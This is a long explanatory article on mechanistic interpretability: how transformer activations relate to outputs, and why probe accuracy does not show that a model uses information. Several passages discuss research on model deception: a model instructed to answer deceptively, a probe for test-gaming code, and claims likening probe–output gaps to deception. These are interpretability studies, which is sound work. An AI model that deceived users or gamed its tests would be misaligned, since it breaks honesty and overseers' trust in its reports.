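# Linking a neural network's internal representations to its behaviour

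## The path from an activation to an output

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, and anyone who has the weights can run the network and save all of these numbers. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals relate to what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

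Full access to a network's activations has not settled how they produce its output. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers extracted syntactic categories, sentence length and many other properties from activations, producing what Barez and colleagues describe as a rich catalogue of the information inside. But the catalogue alone is not enough to explain why a network gave one answer rather than another, or to predict what it will do on an untried input. Both require knowing how an activation becomes an output.

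### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". An open model is more convenient for giving concrete sizes, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists them for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download.

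A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and this prompt is about ten tokens long. A lookup table then maps each token to its embedding, a vector of 2,880 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position.

Thirty-six layers follow, each with an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector of 2,880 numbers and adds it on:

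$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, called normalization, before each part. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream after any layer equals the embedding plus all the contributions so far. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory.

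Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 attention heads, and each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns these scores into weights. It then uses the weights to sum the values, maps the result back to 2,880 numbers, and adds it to the stream. The network predicts the next token from the last position, the word "is", so whatever it computes from "Dallas" has to get there through attention.

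The MLP works on one position at a time. In its textbook form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. (In gpt-oss-120b each layer has 128 alternative MLPs, or experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token.) Nonlinear steps like this one are a large part of why activations are hard to link to outputs, because they make the effect of a change depend on the values already present.

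At the end comes the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $w_i$ of 2,880 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The network takes the final stream vector at the last position, normalizes it, and forms its dot product with each $w_i$. The results are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h_{\text{final}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

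Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. This is the reason for using the logit margin, which is the difference between two tokens' logits. For "Austin" against "Sacramento", the margin is $(w_{\text{Austin}} - w_{\text{Sacramento}}) \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, and $e$ raised to the margin is the ratio of the two probabilities. At a margin of 0 the two tokens are equally likely, and at a margin of 2 "Austin" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Sacramento". The surrounding software then either samples a token from the whole distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, or picks the most likely one.

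One pass through the network yields one token. To get a text, the software appends the token to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until it gets a token that marks the end. The same loop produces tool calls, which the model writes as tokens and the software carries out. *OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model generates a few tokens of reasoning, then a header with the name of a weather function, then the city in a machine-readable format, and then a special token that signals a call. At that token the software stops the loop, runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and starts the model again to write a reply.

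An activation can affect later text in two ways. Attention at later positions can use it directly, and the token it helped to select becomes part of the input to every later forward pass.

### Directions, features and circuits

A direction is a vector in activation space, and the dot product of an activation with it measures how far the activation extends that way. For example, $w_{\text{Austin}} - w_{\text{Sacramento}}$ is a direction, and moving the final stream along it raises the odds of "Austin". According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts in general as directions. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation because of the counterexamples they list.

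The same survey defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Taken strictly, nobody could call anything a feature before running an experiment on it. Everyday usage is looser, mostly because of sparse autoencoders. These are a response to the fact that single neurons often react to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because networks fit more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from one direction $d_i$ per feature:

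$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared error penalizes a bad reconstruction, and the term with $\lambda$ pushes feature strengths towards zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when this feature was turned up, the model's answers began to centre on the bridge. The decomposition is far from complete. The reconstructions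 explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a task. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced a chain in which features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promoted features for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used some shortcut reasoning alongside this chain. The method gave its developers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried,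 including this one.

The Jacobian describes how small changes in activations affect the output. Suppose a margin is the product $ab$ of two activation values, and on some input $a = 2$ and $b = 5$. The Jacobian there is $(5, 2)$, so for small changes the margin moves by roughly 5 times the change in $a$ plus 2 times the change in $b$. Raising $a$ by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.5. Raising both by 1 raises the margin by 8, but the Jacobian predicts 7 because it is only a first-order approximation. On an input where $b = 0$, raising $a$ by 0.1 would not change the margin. In a transformer, the Jacobian from one layer's stream to the final stream is a square matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines this matrix with the unembedding to get the first-order effect of a small change on every logit.

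AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Suppose a detector of false statements gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true statements scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Even a high AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold for flagging a statement as false, or how many true statements would be wrongly flagged at that threshold.

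### Four questions about an internal state

Any claim that ties an internal state to behaviour combines answers to four questions:

1. What information does the activation encode?
2. Which of that information do the later layers use?
3. What does the network put out, as scores, as a token, and as a finished text or tool call?
4. On which inputs do the answers hold?

Researchers usually study what a network encodes by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property from activations. To test whether the network uses that property, they have to change the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed on another input, and steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to change behaviour.

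Similar distinctions have come up in several fields. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, distinguishes between information that is merely present, information that could be used and information that is actually used. An internal state can hold task-relevant information in an easily decoded format and still have no causal effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction one of their principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, and also ask what stays the same when conditions change. They cite a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized what they saw.

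The distinctions matter most when the interpretation of an activation sounds alarming. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and cautioned against inferring too much from their existence. To process a novel about a liar, for example, a model needs some way to encode lying.

### A network with two numbers

Suppose a network answers YES or NO, and its activation just before the output has two coordinates. The value of $h_1$ is positive when the user's wording hints at YES and negative when it hints at NO. The value of $h_2$ is 1 if the correct answer is YES and −1 if it is NO. The logit margin of YES over NO is

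$$m = 3h_1 + 0h_2$$

| Wording hints at | Correct answer | Activation | Margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | (2, 1) | 6 | YES |
| YES | NO | (2, −1) | 6 | YES |
| NO | YES | (−1, 1) | −3 | NO |
| NO | NO | (−1, −1) | −3 | NO |

The sign of $h_2$ gives the correct answer on all four inputs, so a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1. The network gets two of the four wrong because its readout multiplies $h_2$ by zero and depends only on $h_1$. Steering along $h_2$ therefore has no effect at any strength. For the input with activation (2, 1), the margin stays at 6 whether $h_2$ is changed to −1 or to 100. Patching in $h_1$ from an input whose wording hints at NO lowers the margin from 6 to −3 and flips the answer. These effects can all be predicted from the Jacobian, which is $(3, 0)$ everywhere.

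A recording alone would not have revealed that zero. The activation (2, 1) and the margin 6 fit the rule $3h_1$, but they fit $6h_2$ and $2h_1 + 2h_2$ equally well. More recordings help only if the two coordinates vary independently. If users in a data set always hint at the right answer and $h_1$ is always twice $h_2$, the three rules agree on every input, however large the data set is. They differ on the activation (2, −1), where they give 6, −6 and 2. Whether the network uses a coordinate depends on what it would have computed if that coordinate's value had been different, which can't be determined just from a log of the values it did compute.

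Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Saving the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b after each layer, for a prompt of ten tokens, gives a little over a million numbers. In principle, the weights determine which of these numbers the later layers use, and anyone can test this by changing a value and recomputing. But nobody can tell that a value is unused by reading 117 billion parameters, as one can by seeing a coefficient of zero in a formula with two terms. Even with the logits included, the saved numbers also determine only the probabilities for the next token, not which token the software will draw or what text or tool call will follow.

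Information can also get further than it does in the YES/NO network and still not change the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which a label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation equals $Z$, and the logits of classes zero and one are 0 and $Z - 2$. Class zero always has the higher logit, so a network that picks the class with the highest logit always answers zero and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the activation is always right. The label does affect the logits, since the logit of class one is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, but this difference is lost when the network picks the highest logit. If the answer were sampled instead, it would be class one about 12% of the time when $Z$ is 0 and 27% when $Z$ is 1, so the label would affect how often each answer appears.

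This also happens in trained models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines how language models predict sequences from hidden Markov models, in which unseen states generate visible symbols. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe recovered the ideal belief about the hidden state well, but intervening on that belief did not change the output, and neither did patching the full residual stream vector. This is odder than the toy case, where at least $h_1$ matters, and perhaps means that the later computation used information from elsewhere. In other experiments in the same work, patches of the same kind did steer the output, so a good probe result does not show whether patching will have an effect.

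The choice of inputs matters even with two coordinates. Suppose the readout were instead $m = 3h_1 + \max(0, h_2 - 5)$. On all four inputs in the table, the new term is zero and the Jacobian is still $(3, 0)$, so small perturbations around them would again suggest that $h_2$ has no effect. On an unfamiliar input that drove $h_2$ to 7, the new term would add 2 to the margin. Setting $h_2$ to 100 by hand would reveal the term by giving a margin of 101, but would not show whether a real input ever pushes $h_2$ above 5.

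## Information a network holds but does not use

In the YES/NO network, a probe could recover the correct answer from a coordinate that the readout multiplied by zero. Trained networks can also hold unused information, and researchers have had to find indirect ways to distinguish it from information the network uses.

### Training and scoring a probe

Training a probe takes inputs with known labels, a layer to record and a simple classifier. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes that detect harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data was XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words ("How can I kill a person?" against "How can I kill a Python process?"). For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens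 and rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one. The probe turns the resulting vector $x$ into a score and a probability that the prompt is unsafe:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(x_i))\,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The term with $\lambda$ is a regularization penalty that keeps the weights small.

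A probe with thousands of weights can usually fit a few hundred training prompts perfectly, whatever their labels, so only its score on held-out data counts. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each combining safe prompts with the unsafe ones that share their vocabulary, then held out each group in turn for testing and trained on the other seven. Choosing the layer that scores best on the test data inflates the result, because the best of several dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups, and *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose between intervening and abstaining, takes the same precaution. The four probes reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the held-out groups.

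### Why high accuracy does not show use

A prompt contains far more information than the network needs for its answer, such as the prompt's length, its language and whether it begins with a capital letter. Layers tend to preserve this information. In a transformer, the original embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

A network can preserve information about its input without any training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks that receive 32 binary inputs to report, among other things, the value of one of them. Before training, when the weights were still random, a linear classifier could already recover that value from the second-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy, although the network had not yet learned to use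 it.

A probe may also compute a property that the network itself does not. Suppose an activation holds four bits separately, and the label is whether their sum is odd. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to add the bits and predict the label, even if the network never computes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

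### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a second task that a probe can only solve by memorizing. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which every word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog", say, might always count as tag 17. Grammar is no help here. A probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. They trained the same type of probe on both tasks and took the difference:

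$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP predicts random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, so the first layer's higher accuracy may just come from easier access to the word's identity.

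Barez and colleagues still present selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure of how much better a probe does on real labels than on random ones, as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. The measure assumes that a representation cannot help with random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. A representation that identifies words well will help with any task whose labels depend on the word, even if those labels were assigned at random. The paper's probe, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

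Researchers now often design the control around a specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. Control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

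A probe may do well merely by picking up telltale words, so researchers compare it with a text-only baseline. This is a classifier without access to activations, usually logistic regression on word counts that give rare words more weight. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this baseline and a classifier that always guesses the most common label.

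Tsatsos cites work by Wang and others in which classifiers based on word counts matched probes for harmful requests, and both failed on new kinds of data. Tsatsos's own probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, where the wording provides few clues to whether a request is harmful. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat the text baseline modestly before the model reasons and substantially afterwards, which suggests that the reasoning adds information about the decision.

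A linear classifier may predict a label better from a network's activations than from word counts. The activations on a prompt are a function of the prompt, so they cannot contain anything about the label that the text lacks. The classifier does better because the network has put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use and that word counts do not provide, but later layers might not use that information.

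### Removing the information

To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted information and measured the damage. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no probe did more than one percentage point better than guessing the most common label. With a single probe direction $w$, one round of removal is

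$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which makes $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input. They then fed the edited activations to the model's word-prediction layer.

The model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. When all the words are visible in the input, it predicts them correctly 94% of the time. The last column of the table controls for the damage that any edit of this size would do.

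| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
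| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes recover phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. The evidence that BERT uses coarse part of speech is convincing, since removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than five. Supplying the correct tag as an extra input and retraining the prediction layer raised accuracy to 97.3%, so the missing tag is enough to account for the loss.

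The fall from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. That leaves little information of any kind, and random removal did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but with six properties they could have detected only a strong one.

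If accuracy does not fall after a property is removed, that is also only limited evidence that the network does not use it, because the procedure deletes only what linear probes can find and tests only the computation after the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the inputs. When the team masked the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, slightly more than removing random directions.

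### When the probe is at fault

An intervention along a probe's direction can fail because the network does not use the property, or because the probe has found a poor direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out how the latter happens in probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal component of the activations, which is one of a set of uncorrelated axes of variation, the fitted weight is

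$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n}$$

Here $z$ is the activation's coordinate on that axis, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $f$ is the target, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. Suppose one axis has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, which may be only sampling noise. Without regularization the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along an axis on which the activations barely vary. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$ the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

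They tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. They took the model's activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the other person's. The unregularized probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularized probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction that the team had optimized for the effect of the swaps.

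Testing on held-out data would have revealed the bad probe in this case, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test would not have worked for a toy transformer that predicts sequences from a hidden Markov model. On held-out sequences, the unregularized probe recovered the ideal belief about the hidden state roughly ten times more accurately than the regularized one, but it had almost no effect on the output.

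A network may still use a property even if intervening along one probe direction does not change its behaviour. Regularizing the probe does not guarantee a good direction either. The team chose the regularization strength by looking at the effects of interventions, and the theory does not cover the logistic probes that most researchers use.

### A probe's direction, feature by feature

A direction that affects the output may still combine components the model uses with components it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as True or False. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and deleting the probe's whole direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's answers.

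The team then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for that layer in two ways. One ranking used alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. The other used the average size of the derivative of the True-over-False logit margin with respect to the feature's strength $f_i$. The two top hundreds had 12 features in common, against 0.6 expected by chance. To ablate a set $S$ of features, the team subtracted their contributions:

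$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Ablating 16 features that were high on both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that were high only on the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Yet ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model kept giving valid True or False answers throughout.

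The probe-only features are not completely inert, though. They flip several times as many answers as random features, and when the team chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5%. A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, changes the interpretation more:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
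|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest derivative | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The team found the set in the top row by training a mask to reconstruct the probe's score from a small number of features, which accounts for how strongly each feature fires as well as its alignment. Those 16 features have nearly the same effect as the entire direction, and they also move the probe most. The study is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting a probe from its weights alone than against using probes to find what matters.

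The ablation also pushed the model towards answering False without making it honest. In one run with the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model. When the team tried a second probe, for code that games its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score, and they drew no causal conclusions from it.

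### Readable from the start of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the gap between reading and influencing through training. The Pythia models are useful for this because their developers published copies from throughout the training run. Xun took six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight copies of each from step 1,000 to step 143,000. On four families of simple tasks, Xun measured:

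1. how well a logistic probe on the residual stream predicts the target label;
2. how well the model's own logit margin predicts it;
3. how much the margin changes after adding the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activation.

To judge the change in margin $e$, Xun compared it with the changes from random directions of the same length,

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

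and treated values between −2 and 2 as no effect.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from the first copy onwards. The outputs took much longer to reach a high AUROC. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin's AUROC was 0.524 at step 1,000, which is close to guessing, and 0.909 at the end. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. In four of the other five, it pushed the answer the wrong way, always within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect ($z = 2.49$, in the largest model at step 8,000) was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 values would fall outside the band by chance, so this effect may well be noise.

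Over the same period, the typical size of the activation along the probe direction grew 57-fold in the largest model. By the end, the effect of the edit was about 0.1% of that size. Xun takes this to mean that the readout relies less and less on the variable.

That claim is stronger than the results support. By the end of training, the largest model's margin distinguishes the labels fairly well, so information about them must reach the output somehow. The null results concern only one direction at one layer, and Emneby and colleagues showed how easily a probe can miss the direction that matters. The study could also have missed small effects, because the measurement noise for the two largest models was 0.029 and 0.033, while the largest effect in the study was 0.016.

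The probe directions did not become effective later either, since none of the final copies responded to steering. The better-supported finding is that labels can be read inside the network long before they can be read in its output. This may be partly because the labels are easy. A probe that is nearly perfect at step 1,000 is probably detecting something close to the surface of the prompt, much as a linear classifier could recover an input from an untrained network. A replication on two OLMo-2 models also supported the finding, but only weakly under the study's preregistered rules.

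### One function, many representations

There are also mathematical reasons to expect a loose connection between what a network represents and what it does. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so that $h = W_1 x$ and $y = W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1\, x$$

Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activation from $h$ to $Qh$ and leaves every output unchanged. For example, let the hidden layer hold two inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ and let the output be $x_1$. Multiplying the second hidden unit by 10 gives it 100 times the variance but does not affect the output. Anyone who judged the network by its most variable unit would then focus on the irrelevant input.

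Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the full set of optimal weights for such networks. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, they chose optimal weights that make the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they turned the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

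Trained networks do not normally contain elephants, and the same work offers an explanation. If small random errors affect the weights, then with suitable scaling the expected loss depends on

$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds all the training inputs. Networks that tolerate such errors best keep both terms as small as possible, and in these networks the training data fully determines how similar the activations for any two inputs are. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs has this consequence. How far a particular language model is from the arbitrary end of the range is an empirical question.

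Ordinary training also skews representations, in fairly predictable ways. Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The networks learned both perfectly and reported them through separate outputs. To see how strongly each feature $f$ figured in the activations $\phi(x)$, centred at zero, the researchers predicted the activations linearly from the feature and computed the share of variance explained:

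$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - W_f f(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2}$$

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

Networks represent easy features more strongly than hard ones partly because they learn the easy ones first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also take several forms that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads it over more dimensions. Common features accounted for more variance than rare ones, and in transformers, features that came earlier in the output accounted for more than later ones. However, some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn, and certain combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature.

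The hard feature was no less important to the output. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction flipped the network's labels for that feature, and only extremely large pushes changed its labels for the other. Flipping the labels for the hard feature took a much smaller push.

This creates the opposite risk from the one in probing, because researchers may overlook a small signal that the network depends on. The top principal components of these activations show two clear clusters for the easy feature and no trace of the hard one. Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers tend to intervene on what tools like principal component analysis have already found. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked like this would use information at every step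 that no simple probe could recover.

### What decodability is good for

Elazar and colleagues treat decodability as a first requirement, reasoning that the model cannot be using the information if a probe does no better than chance. The encryption example shows that this is too strong for linear probes, since the information may be present in a form they cannot read. A linear probe's success is more informative than its failure, because it shows that later layers have access to the information in a form that a single dot product can extract, and it suggests where to intervene. For example, Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe and found 16 features with most of the truth direction's effect.

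For detection, it may not matter whether the model uses the information, because flagging dangerous requests only requires a score that separates them from harmless ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe that learns how much weight to give each token did this significantly better than a classifier based on word statistics. Xun likewise regards probes as good for detection even where they are useless for control. Probes can also keep working on later versions of a model. Tsatsos applied probes for base models to later versions in which the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, and AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

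A detector needs its correlation to hold on the inputs it will be used on. Tsatsos's probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench at a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

These labels describe the request. If a label instead describes an action the model is about to take, it matters again whether the model uses the information the probe relies on. If that information has no influence on the action, the probe will give the same score when the action changes.

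## Correct internal answers that do not reach the output

A probe on a language model's activations can answer a question correctly when the model itself answers wrongly. This does not show whether the network had worked out the right answer or, if it had, where it lost that answer. Many researchers have nevertheless concluded, typically from this kind of evidence, that language models contain knowledge that is missing from their outputs.

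### How the claim arose

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models. The first took whichever answer the model made more probable. The second used a linear probe, trained on the final hidden state to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The probe was always at least slightly more accurate. For GPT-J, it was right on 88.6% of science exam questions, compared with 84.1% for the model's own answers. On CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims, the probe was right 71.0% of the time and the model's own answers 50.4%.

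Liu and colleagues' results give little support to some earlier work that likened such gaps to deception. Deception should produce many questions on which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, but the team found a significant number of these only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. The comparison also favoured the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was given none. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, the model's own answers beat the probe on two of three data sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

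*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes detect errors much better at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, than at the last token of the response. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the answer token had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token and 0.75 for the best score computed from output probabilities. In some cases, the probe scored a correct answer higher while the model kept generating a wrong one. The probes did not generalise to tasks that need different skills, so they were not detecting a general marker of truth.

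Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a definition. For one question, let $\Omega$ be all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a score computed from the model. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

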